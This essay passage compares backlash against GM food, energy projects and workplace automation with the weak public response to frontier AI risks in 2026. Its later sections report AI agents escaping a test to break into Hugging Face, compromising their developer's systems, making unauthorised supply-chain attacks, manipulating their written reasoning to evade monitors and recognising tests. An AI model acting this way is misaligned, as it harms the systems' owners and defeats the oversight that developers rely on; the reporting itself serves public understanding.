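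*The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament's science office, describes the debate of 1996 as low-key. Pressure grew in 1998. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, took GM ingredients out of its own-brand food, and the Prince of Wales called for a public debate about growing GM crops. In August a television documentary featured Arpad Pusztai, a scientist who said that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. His institute suspended him for publicising results that other scientists hadn't reviewed.

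In February 1999 *The Guardian* published a letter from about twenty scientists supporting Pusztai, and for over a week GM food was the lead story in the national press and on television. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside 10 Downing Street. The Conservative leader, William Hague, demanded a moratorium and the prime minister, Tony Blair, refused, which made GM food a party issue for the first time. Hess found that parties out of power took up smart meters in much the same way.

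Several newspapers became campaigners themselves. When Blair said he was happy to eat GM food, the *Daily Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster", while *The Daily Telegraph*, which rarely supported Labour, reported it as "Blair gives his blessing to GM foods". Political journalists wrote roughly a third of the news stories in Durant and Lindsey's sample, and science journalists roughly a tenth.

A quarter of the articles on GM food in January 1999 also mentioned BSE or something related to it, compared with 13% over the whole five months. Durant and Lindsey take this as strong evidence that BSE helped to start the debate. The figures show that journalists connected the two, though readers may not have. The connection was reasonable in one respect, since people had already learned from BSE that official assurances about food could be wrong. Slovic would call that a signal, and it made GM food,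 which was new and had no proven victims, look like the next scandal.

But BSE can't explain the pattern across Europe. Britain had nearly all the cases, yet its opposition to GM food was only average. Austria, which had found no infected cows by 1999, was among the most hostile countries.

### Fewer supporters

The best figures on European opinion come from *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000), which reports a 1999 survey of 16,082 people. Respondents judged whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Only three of the sixteen possible combinations of yes-or-no answers were common. Supporters saw benefits and no risk, risk-tolerant supporters saw some risk but accepted it, and opponents saw risk and nothing good.

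Among people who gave one of these three sets of answers, opponents of GM food rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999. These percentages leave out everyone with mixed or missing answers, who were more than half the sample by 1999, so they don't show how opinion changed across Europe as a whole. Gaskell also gives the shares of all respondents, which are rather different.

| View of GM food, as a share of everyone surveyed | 1996 | 1999 |
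|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 16% | 10% |
| Risk-tolerant supporters | 16% | 11% |
| Opponents | 20% | 24% |
| Mixed or missing answers | 48% | 55% |

Opponents gained four percentage points, while the two kinds of supporter together lost eleven. Each survey questioned different people, so the results can't show how individuals moved between groups. Still, GM food seems to have lost supporters faster than it gained opponents, and few people were left to defend it when the campaign reached the supermarkets.

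### Supermarkets and small countries

A supermarket may drop an ingredient even if most of its customers don't care about it. Suppose GM soya saves a chain £1 million a year, but 1% of its customers, who bring in £2 million of profit, would switch to a rival that had stopped selling it. The chain does better by dropping GM soya, even though the other 99% would have stayed. Once one chain drops it, the others therefore have a reason to do the same.

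The supermarket chain Iceland was the first to withdraw genetically modified ingredients. Its chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, and it could buy unmodified soya from Brazil. Gaskell reports that other chains followed mainly to protect their competitive position, not for safety reasons, but people in focus groups took the withdrawals as proof of danger. One participant said, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

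Schurman and Munro (2009) compared the British and American campaigns against GM food in *Targeting capital*. The two movements were similar, but the British one effectively closed the national market to GM food, while the American one had a negligible effect. They attribute much of the difference to the structure and culture of the food industry. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, often under their own names, so campaigners had only a few companies to persuade and shoppers knew whom to blame. Schurman (2004) makes a similar argument about Western Europe in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*.

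European politics also helped opponents of GM food. In June 1999 France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg said they would block new GM approvals until the European Union tightened its rules. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority. The European Commission could in principle have approved products without that majority, but it chose not to, and new approvals stopped until 2004. Tiberghien and Papic describe how this system gave campaign groups and small countries repeated chances to disrupt decisions.

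### The American calm

By about 2000, GM seed accounted for over half of America's soya, a quarter of its maize and more than 70% of its cotton, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight*. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that GM food generally needed no special label, so most shoppers did not know which products contained GM ingredients. Gaskell adds that Americans had debated biotechnology at length and settled their rules before the crops arrived, whereas European governments were still arguing about theirs.

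American campaigners also lacked some obvious allies. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group known for attacking unhealthy food, didn't oppose Monsanto's genetically engineered hormone for dairy cows, according to The Nation's *Food Fight Comes to America*. Activists did uncover a scandal when they found StarLink, a GM maize approved only as animal feed, in food for people. Companies had to recall products worth millions of dollars, but supermarkets kept selling other GM foods. A focusing event can therefore pass without a mass backlash if people still trust the regulator or campaigners can't hurt the retailers.

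The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* reports one scholar's view that European resistance grew out of falling confidence in science, after events not directly related to genetic engineering. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* points instead to changes in how European politicians regulated risk generally. The two explanations are compatible, because politicians who had just misjudged the safety of beef had good reason to regulate genetically modified soya strictly.

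European opinion eventually affected American farming through trade. In May 2004 Monsanto dropped its plans to sell GM wheat. Many farmers in the United States and Canada had feared they couldn't sell it in Europe or Japan, according to the Financial Times' *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004).

### Insulin, cheese and tomato purée

People accepted some other uses of genetic engineering more readily than GM soya, sometimes in the same countries. In the late 1970s the American company Genentech put the gene for human insulin into bacteria, and US regulators approved the resulting drug about five years later, according to the Sentience Institute. Diabetics adopted it without a mass backlash. In Gaskell's survey, only 13% of people with a settled view opposed medicines made this way. Putting human genes into bacteria sounds at least as strange as putting a plant gene into maize,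 but people could see what the medicine was for.

The German company Hoechst had much more trouble with insulin made by modified bacteria. It applied in 1984 to produce the drug in Frankfurt but didn't begin until 1998, after years of protests and legal challenges. The factory was a visible site that needed a permit, and the Green party, which opposed genetic engineering, joined the state government in 1985. Meanwhile, German patients could use imported insulin made the same way. *From Streets to Suites* examines how the anti-genetics movement affected German drug companies.

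British cheesemakers had been using chymosin from genetically modified yeast since the early 1990s. This enzyme, which curdles milk, traditionally came from the stomachs of slaughtered calves, so companies sold cheese made with the yeast version as vegetarian. In 1995 and 1996, two supermarket chains began to sell purée from GM tomatoes. Sainsbury's labelled its cans, which sold briskly (Nettleton, 1999) and were cheaper than ordinary purée.

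Some campaign groups opposed the cheese and the purée, but consumers generally liked both. Unlike the imported soya, each offered shoppers some benefit, and people who objected to the purée could read the label and buy a different can. Sainsbury's still stopped selling the purée in 1999, when it gave up GM food altogether. A label and a low price had been enough to keep the purée on sale for three years, but they weren't enough once shoppers were willing to change supermarkets to avoid GM food. The cheese stayed on sale because shoppers had little reason to notice it. Makers regard chymosin as a processing aid and don't list it on the label as a GM ingredient.

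### Opposition at any price

Some people may oppose GM food whatever its risks and benefits. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin, 2016) found that 64% of its American sample opposed genetic modification. Of these opponents, 71% (45% of the whole sample) agreed that it should be illegal no matter how great the benefits and how minor the risks. These "absolutists" felt more disgust than other people at the thought of someone eating GM food.

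Edward Royzman and colleagues (2020) doubt that many of the people who agree to a ban on GM food "no matter what" are really absolutists. The researchers argue that most opponents think GM food is unsafe and not much use. Someone who is sure of that may agree to the ban without seriously imagining a GM food that is safe and valuable. In earlier work, the same group found that fear predicted opposition better than disgust did.

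This dispute matters less for explaining backlash than it seems, because Scott and his co-authors and their critics are all describing the United States, where there was no revolt. Even if the true share of absolutists is half what the survey found, over a fifth of Americans held an uncompromising view of food that most of them ate every week. In 2013, William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University found a likely reason they didn't revolt. When asked what else should be on food labels, 7% of Americans mentioned genetic modification, but 73% wanted a mandatory label when asked about it directly. Opposition was widespread but had low salience, as it does for AI.

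### Twenty places that could have revolted

The organiser thesis is less convincing because its supporters have mostly studied successful movements. In *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet (2012) tried to correct this by starting with places where people had something to protest about. They chose 20 American communities facing proposals for large energy projects, such as gas terminals, for which federal law required a full environmental review. They found very little opposition overall. McAdam later counted 28 protests, all but four of them in a single community, the only one to develop a real movement. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for its jobs and money. Contexts' *Frack Yes* describes a similar welcome for gas drilling in rural Pennsylvania.

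Wright and Boudet (2012), in *To Act or Not to Act*, also analysed 20 such communities but counted movements in ten, evidently because their count included milder opposition. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What Makes People Mobilize*, people were more likely to mobilise if their area had no similar industry or if they had fought a similar project before. Political openings and local resources were present where people mobilised but weren't enough to explain why they did.

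To find these patterns, Wright and Boudet scored each community from 0 to 1 on how well it fitted descriptions such as "unused to this industry". A community's score for a combination of descriptions is the lowest of its separate scores. The method then measures how reliably a combination goes with mobilisation:

consistency = sum of min(x, y) / sum of x

where x is a community's score for the combination and y is its score for mobilisation. If three towns have x scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and y scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the consistency is 1.6 / 1.7, or about 0.94, which is high. But a researcher with 20 cases can try many combinations, and some will fit by luck.

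McAdam concludes that objective threats predict movements poorly and that movements depend more on whether a group comes to see something as a threat. This supports the view that organisers help explain backlash, but an industry's unfamiliarity is partly a feature of the project itself. Unfamiliarity resembles Slovic's "unknown risk", and familiarity with the industry may explain why the Swedish towns that accepted nuclear waste were ones that already had nuclear plants.

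Giordono, Boudet and colleagues (2018), in *Opposition "overblown"?*, examined 53 proposed wind farms in the western United States and found that some opposition was fairly common but mostly took mild forms, such as using official channels. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) looked only at energy projects that people had resisted, 649 in all, and found that over a quarter had been cancelled, suspended or delayed. Both findings can be right, since protest may be rare and still work fairly often where it happens.

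### Who strikes over AI

Fear of losing work to AI is widespread. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that August found that 71% worried it would put too many people out of work permanently. This shared fear has not been enough to produce a mass movement against AI at work, and most of the action has come from people who already had a union.

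Hollywood is the best-known case. In May 2023, 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days, and in July the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, began a 118-day strike. Pay was the main issue in both, but the unions also wanted limits on AI. The studios had initially responded to the writers' AI proposals by offering an annual meeting about technology. Under the final agreements, studios can't make writers use AI, and they need an actor's consent to create a digital copy of them.

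Screenwriters had lost few jobs to AI at that point, but translators were already suffering. In January 2024, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators who answered a survey by Britain's Society of Authors said they had already lost work to generative AI. The respondents were volunteers, so the true shares may be lower. Translators had a trade union, the society itself, but they never mounted anything like the Hollywood strikes because they had no way to stop production. They usually work alone for many clients, whereas the Hollywood studios bargain together on a contract that expires on a known date. Competition law may also treat American freelancers as an illegal cartel if they agree on minimum rates.

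The features of the deployment mattered in Hollywood too. The actors' union said that studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and then use their likenesses forever, which the studios denied. Copying someone's face intrudes on them personally as well as threatening their income, and it is much easier to explain on a picket line than a change in demand for labour.

Other organised workers have followed. Nurses protested against AI outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco in 2024, and video-game performers went on strike for almost a year, mainly over digital copies of their voices and movements. Dockworkers on the American east coast stopped work for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation, though much of the machinery they feared doesn't use AI. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai's South Korean factories said it would not allow any humanoid robots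 into them without an agreement.

Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most people who fear for their jobs have no union to act through. The losses can also be hard to see. If a law firm uses AI and hires five fewer graduates, no graduate can know that they would have got one of those jobs.

### When companies organise

Companies threatened by backlash can organise too, and they usually have more money. In 2012 California voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on GM food. In a September poll by the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times*, 61% supported it. Food and biotechnology companies spent about $46 million opposing it, around five times as much as supporters spent, and ran advertisements warning of higher grocery bills. By late October support had fallen to 44%, and the measure lost with 48.6% of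 the vote. The money probably mattered, although support for fluoridation also used to collapse during campaigns when its opponents had little to spend.

AI companies began spending heavily on elections in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up its own committees for state elections. But the industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

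Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Advertisements against him attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same approach in 2024, when its super PAC spent over $130 million on advertisements that rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. The approach suits an issue that voters give little thought to, because it can make politicians fear the industry without drawing voters' attention to its products, but it doesn't improve those voters' opinion of AI.

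Corporate money does not always decide votes in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had wanted the moratorium. State governors, children's charities and musicians had objected, so the companies were up against groups that senators already listened to.

### What organisers need from a technology

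The organiser thesis is difficult to disprove because its supporters can always attribute the absence of a backlash to weak organisation. Britain's anti-GM campaigners offer a fairer test because they opposed several products in the same country. They failed against the cheese but succeeded against the soya, which was a better target because it had arrived unlabelled and gave shoppers no obvious benefit. Britain and the United States reacted differently to the same soya because their supermarkets, political systems and levels of trust in regulators differed.

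A deployment's features and its opponents' organisation therefore seem to multiply each other's effect, so if either is very weak, strengthening the other achieves little. The features give people a grievance, and organisation determines whether anyone acts on it. The two aren't wholly separate, since campaigners can teach people to see a grievance, as the early critics of genetic engineering did, and an unpopular building can prompt its opponents to organise. But even Hollywood's unions would probably struggle to start a revolt against AI search summaries, which people can scroll past. A campaign against AI hiring software would have a stronger grievance to work with, but its organisers would first have to find the applicants.

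## Which of these features frontier AI risks have and lack

Campaigners against frontier AI would have even more trouble finding victims than campaigners against hiring software, because most of the harm researchers fear hasn't happened. Much of the debate concerns five risks: developers' use of their own models for AI research, models that act against their developers' intentions, help with cyber attacks, help with biological weapons, and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. The quality of the evidence for these risks varies a good deal.

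### Five risks in 2026

Developers usually use a new model internally before they sell it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien et al.) reports that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Internal versions can also have fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes models that comply with any request, and internal systems that can change a company's code or start training new models.

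At OpenAI in mid-August, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). This figure measures running time, which can include hours spent on a mistake, although Kahn (2026) describes it as three days of research output in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Success rates are more informative. By November the agents could complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but they failed at about 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models. Anthropic's model Claude writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

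People at OpenAI still decide what to research and whether to release a model. The danger is that a flawed model could pass its flaws on to the models it helps build, or that AI could advance research faster than people can make it safe. OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement, in which models develop their successors.

A model that an organisation relies on heavily, for example to write much of its critical code, might also exploit its position. Anthropic rated this threat "very low" in the spring of 2026 and "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes unauthorised supply-chain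 attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than the company's earlier models did. Developers try to catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can manipulate what they write.

The best evidence concerns hacking. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate weak point. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just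 over five hours and cost about $50. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test is better evidence of what a criminal could do with a stolen or unrestricted copy than of what an ordinary subscriber could do.

Evidence on biological weapons is older and less direct. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models in chemistry, biology and hacking for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It concluded that the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of both sciences, and its testers could still get round every model's safeguards, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). An attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill, so these results can't show how much easier an attack has become. Safeguards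 can also fail in more ordinary ways. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons that had lasted eleven months. Contractors had held 133 million chats with the filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Power could concentrate in AI companies if they keep their best models for themselves. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that a company whose model speeds up research has good reason not to share it with competitors. A few people may also control these companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's share filing that its founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special share. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds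 that a few insiders could misuse a powerful model without outsiders knowing. Another fear is that government leaders who can replace soldiers and officials with AI will no longer need their cooperation, though so far this rests more on argument than on evidence.

### How the risks rate

The ratings below are judgements of what a person with no special knowledge could have noticed by December 2026, before any catastrophe and without a campaign to point it out. The last row rates a data centre for comparison.

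| | Personal intrusion | Mandate | Visible site | Traceable victim | Organised opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal deployment and AI-led research** | None | None | Weak | None | Weak |
| **Models acting against developers' intentions** | None | None | None | Weak | Weak |
| **Help with cyber attacks** | Moderate | None | None | Moderate | Weak |
| **Help with biological weapons** | None before an attack | None | None | None before an attack | Weak |
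| **Concentration of power** | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | Moderate |
| **Data centre planned for a small town** | Weak | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |

The biological weapons risk rates low on intrusiveness because the rating applies to the deployment, which is a model answering questions. That doesn't intrude on anyone's body, though any disease that resulted from it would. A facial recognition camera, by contrast, intrudes on people when it is working as intended.

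Cyber attacks rate higher because they already have victims, and the harm can be very personal, as when someone's medical records appear online. Victims know that something has happened to them and may learn which gang was responsible, but they will rarely know whether the gang used AI, or whose AI it was. The Hugging Face break-in had an identifiable victim and a known culprit, so harm from models acting against their developers' intentions can be traced in at least some cases. However, the victim was a technology company, and few people can picture themselves in its place.

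It is also debatable whether frontier AI risks have a visible site. Protesters can gather at the data centres where models run and at the laboratories' offices. But a data centre looks the same whether it is running an unreleased model or storing photographs. The people who live beside it object to the noise and the electricity bills, and the model puts them in no more danger than people a thousand miles away.

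Organised opposition is the hardest feature to rate. Besides the open letters and the election committees that favour safeguards, campaign groups such as PauseAI have protested against frontier AI. This opposition has a lot of expertise and money but few members compared with the campaigns against data centres. Concentration of power rates higher on this feature because trade unions and anti-monopoly campaigners were already fighting large technology companies for other reasons. It gets a weak rating for mandate because a government can make people deal with its AI systems, but no single decision hands power over.

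Other analysts might rate several of these features a step higher or lower. But even if every frontier rating went up a step, none of the five risks would have a strong mandate or a highly visible site, the features that gave opponents of smart meters and data centres a definite target.

### A town's data centre and a laboratory's model

Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned a rezoning for data centres. A useful comparison is Model 2, which Anthropic had for internal use only in July 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes it as the company's most capable model at the time, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall.

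The people with the most to lose in Wilmington lived near the rezoned land and could find the boundary on a map. Other customers on the same electricity grid might have paid more, but they were a much larger group and each had less at stake. The people closest to Model 2 were Anthropic's own employees, who are paid to work with it. Kwon and Casper argue that outsiders should care about internal models anyway, because they help determine which models the public gets later and how soon. Model 2 might work properly and harm nobody, or it might put a hidden flaw into a successor that could affect millions of people. People in any one town have about as much at stake as people anywhere else, so no town has a particular reason to start a campaign.

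Wilmington's residents could learn about the rezoning from the usual public notices before the council voted. The public learned about Model 2 when Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). The model had existed for at least 30 days by then, and The Next Web reports that it hadn't been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a public release. Staff may be using a model before the company itself has finished assessing the risks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad use inside the company.

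In both cases, people can easily name someone to blame. Wilmington had councillors who voted for the rezoning and a developer who wanted it, and Model 2 belongs to Anthropic. Connecting a later harm to the model is harder. Suppose that in 2027 a new version of Claude leaves a security hole in a hospital's software, and thieves use it to steal patients' records. The fault might come from code that Model 2 wrote, the data Anthropic used in training, a human researcher's mistake or the hospital's own instructions. The patients would know about the theft, and perhaps about the hole, but could hardly trace the theft to a decision made in the summer of 2026. Noise from a data centre is much easier to trace, although the centre's effect on an electricity bill is not.

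Wilmington's residents could undo the rezoning by voting, but nobody outside Anthropic could vote on Model 2, and the company needed no permit to use it. People could cancel their subscriptions or write to a legislator, but neither would have stopped the model's work that week.

A laboratory can stop its own work. In July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. But restricting one model can move work to another. In August, after OpenAI tightened security around Astra, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while that for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that total computing power for this work fell by only about 2%.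 A data centre developer can also go elsewhere, but it has to find more land and persuade another council.

### Dread, novelty and distrust

Frontier risks have several features that psychologists associate with alarm. An epidemic started with AI's help, or a model that nobody could control, would closely fit the definition of dread risk. Cyber attacks and the concentration of power fit it less well. The victims of most cyber attacks lose money and time, though an attack on a hospital could kill, and power can become concentrated without anybody dying.

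Scientists also understand these risks poorly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes a lack of stable scientific consensus and says that most standards for managing AI risk were written for systems that do a single job. Pachocki calls AI an "alien mind". But people have feared plagues and tyrants for centuries, and AI is only a new possible cause of them. Novelty may not increase alarm much, since the 2013 repeat of the Oregon survey linked the unknown factor with lower perceived risk.

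Finally, the companies are rich, and many people distrust them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Distrust of large technology companies helped explain opposition to data centres in the University of Virginia's experiment, and it could turn people against frontier models too. So far, though, distrust hasn't stopped people from using the same companies' chatbots every day. It seems to make people quicker to oppose something when they already have a way to do so.

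### Nothing to refuse

Exposure to these risks is involuntary, because people outside the companies never agreed to it. But they received no letter about it, whereas BC Hydro's customers received one about their meters. Even an engineer at a lab might struggle to say when the exposure began. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems change continuously, without the release dates that customers expect. Staff might let a model edit more of the company's code in March, run unsupervised for longer in May and help to train its successor in July. Each change could look like an ordinary decision about office software, and at no point would anyone have decided to accept the total risk.

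Refusing would also do little for the person who refused. A household that turns down a smart meter keeps its electricity data private, but giving up chatbots does not make a person any safer from an engineered epidemic. In Hirschman's terms, such a person has no exit, which ought to give them more reason to use their voice. But a laboratory can start using its own model without asking any public body, whereas opponents of fluoridation could take their complaints to a council that had yet to vote.

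People can protest a harm that nobody mandated. City smog didn't come from a single decision, and people still campaigned for clean air. But they could see and smell the smog, and they knew which chimneys produced some of it. Involuntary exposure is harder to oppose when people can neither perceive it nor identify a decision to reverse.

### Secret, technical and unread

Frontier AI risks are partly visible to the public. AI companies publish a great deal about their models, including long documents called system cards, which describe the tests a model has been through and the dangers they revealed. Anthropic has said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. But Apollo Research (2025), a safety organisation, called internal deployment a "blind spot". To work out what the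 public can't see, it helps to distinguish information that is secret, information that is technical and information that hardly anyone reads.

Some information about these risks is secret. One of Anthropic's risk reports has an entire appendix blacked out. Kahn reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page and that the company hadn't disclosed the incident before evidence of it emerged. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose, but adds that this credit assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst. Outsiders have no way to check that assumption.

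Secrecy may grow as reporting becomes more formal. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information to private channels. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing general summaries and giving sensitive details, such as how much autonomy internal models have, to trusted outsiders. Full publication could help competitors or hackers. But a person deciding whether to worry would probably want to know how long a model works without supervision, and might never find out under this arrangement.

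Other information is public but takes expertise to interpret. Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's own capability index, with wide margins of error. Few people could tell whether that difference should worry them. Specialists also have difficulty assessing models, because some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and because models are getting better at recognising tests.

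The contractor chats were neither secret nor especially technical once Anthropic had disclosed them. Anyone can understand that a company left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million conversations. But the disclosure was in a 186-page report, so most people could learn of it only from someone who had read that far. The same fact can also move from one category to another. Model 2 was secret in July, and a month later it was in a report that few people were willing to read.

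The distinction matters because publicity can't supply every missing feature. Journalists found the contractor chats and The Next Web put them in a headline, but readers learned of no one who had been harmed, and they had no hearing to attend. GM soya had no known victims either, but shoppers could switch supermarkets. A reader worried about the filters could cancel a Claude subscription, but that would not make them safer from a biological attack unless enough other customers also cancelled to make Anthropic change its practices.

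## Whether frontier risks can still become a mass cause

Campaigners are trying to build a movement against frontier AI despite the lack of victims, but they disagree about what to tell people. Some want to say openly that AI could kill everyone. Others would start with jobs and children and raise the risk of catastrophe once people are listening. Researchers have compared the two approaches in surveys, and the events of 2026 have since tested them on the public.

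### Eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn which messages about the dangers of AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity). In October 2025 they tested the messages on 1,063 Americans. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and people chose the most and the least compelling.

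Everyone answered 15 of these questions. The method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas a rating scale lets them call every message important. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). If people had chosen at random, they would have picked each message as best in a quarter of its appearances and as worst in another quarter, for a score of zero. A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score about 0.14.

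Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to pick messages on the other three themes as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. Most groups ranked it last or second-last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

These scores are relative, so one theme has to come last even if all six would get people to protest. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. One line about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. People were predicting their own behaviour, and it is much easier to say you will go to a meeting than to go. Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that want the public to pressure governments over AI, and the result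 supports the strategy they recommend.

Extinction also came last in a British trial in March 2026. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. Job losses, the top theme in America, scored only 58. The American focus groups may explain why. People there cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they saw little for a politician to do.

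Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction does badly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they struggle to relate to something nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. Their results count against the first, because weapons of mass destruction are just as deadly a subject and did better than inequality. Most people can picture a bomb or an epidemic, but software taking over the world is hard to picture outside of films.

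### Whether to lead with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with harms people already know and then direct the anger towards broader rules. For example, outrage over a teenager's suicide might lead to a law requiring companies to test their chatbots before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. The same law could also cover a model that might help somebody make a weapon. They compare this strategy to the environmental movement, which joined separate worries about air, wildlife and energy into one cause. They admit that the strategy could produce only age limits and parental controls.

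Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes the opposite view. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he has urged other worried researchers to be just as blunt. He thinks listeners take a danger more seriously when the speaker doesn't seem embarrassed by it. Another argument for bluntness is practical, since a remedy for a small harm may do nothing about a large one. Campaigners who hide their main reason also risk losing people's trust when it comes out, as West Midlands Police did after presenting counter-terrorism cameras as crime prevention.

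Critics of extinction warnings, including Luccioni and LaCroix, say they distract people from harms that are already happening. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that worrying about one doesn't make people worry less about the other. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited and one subject can easily displace another.

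Hoes and Gilardi's result is compatible with the message tests, because a headline can make people more worried about extinction and still get fewer of them to sign something than a headline about children would. The dispute is partly about whether campaigners need the public. ControlAI, a British campaign group with a small staff, has used direct warnings to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians to support its position publicly. A legislator who takes the danger seriously can propose a law without waiting for public pressure, although the bill may not survive lobbying if voters don't care about it.

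The everyday approach has had mixed results so far. Campaigns about data centres and children have attracted more support and changed more decisions than any campaign about extinction, but they have won little beyond what they asked for. A zoning ban or a companion-chatbot law does not make a company test a model it uses only internally. Worry about jobs, the best theme in the American test, has also grown without producing a mass movement. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

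### The break-in and the warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when some of them escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot.

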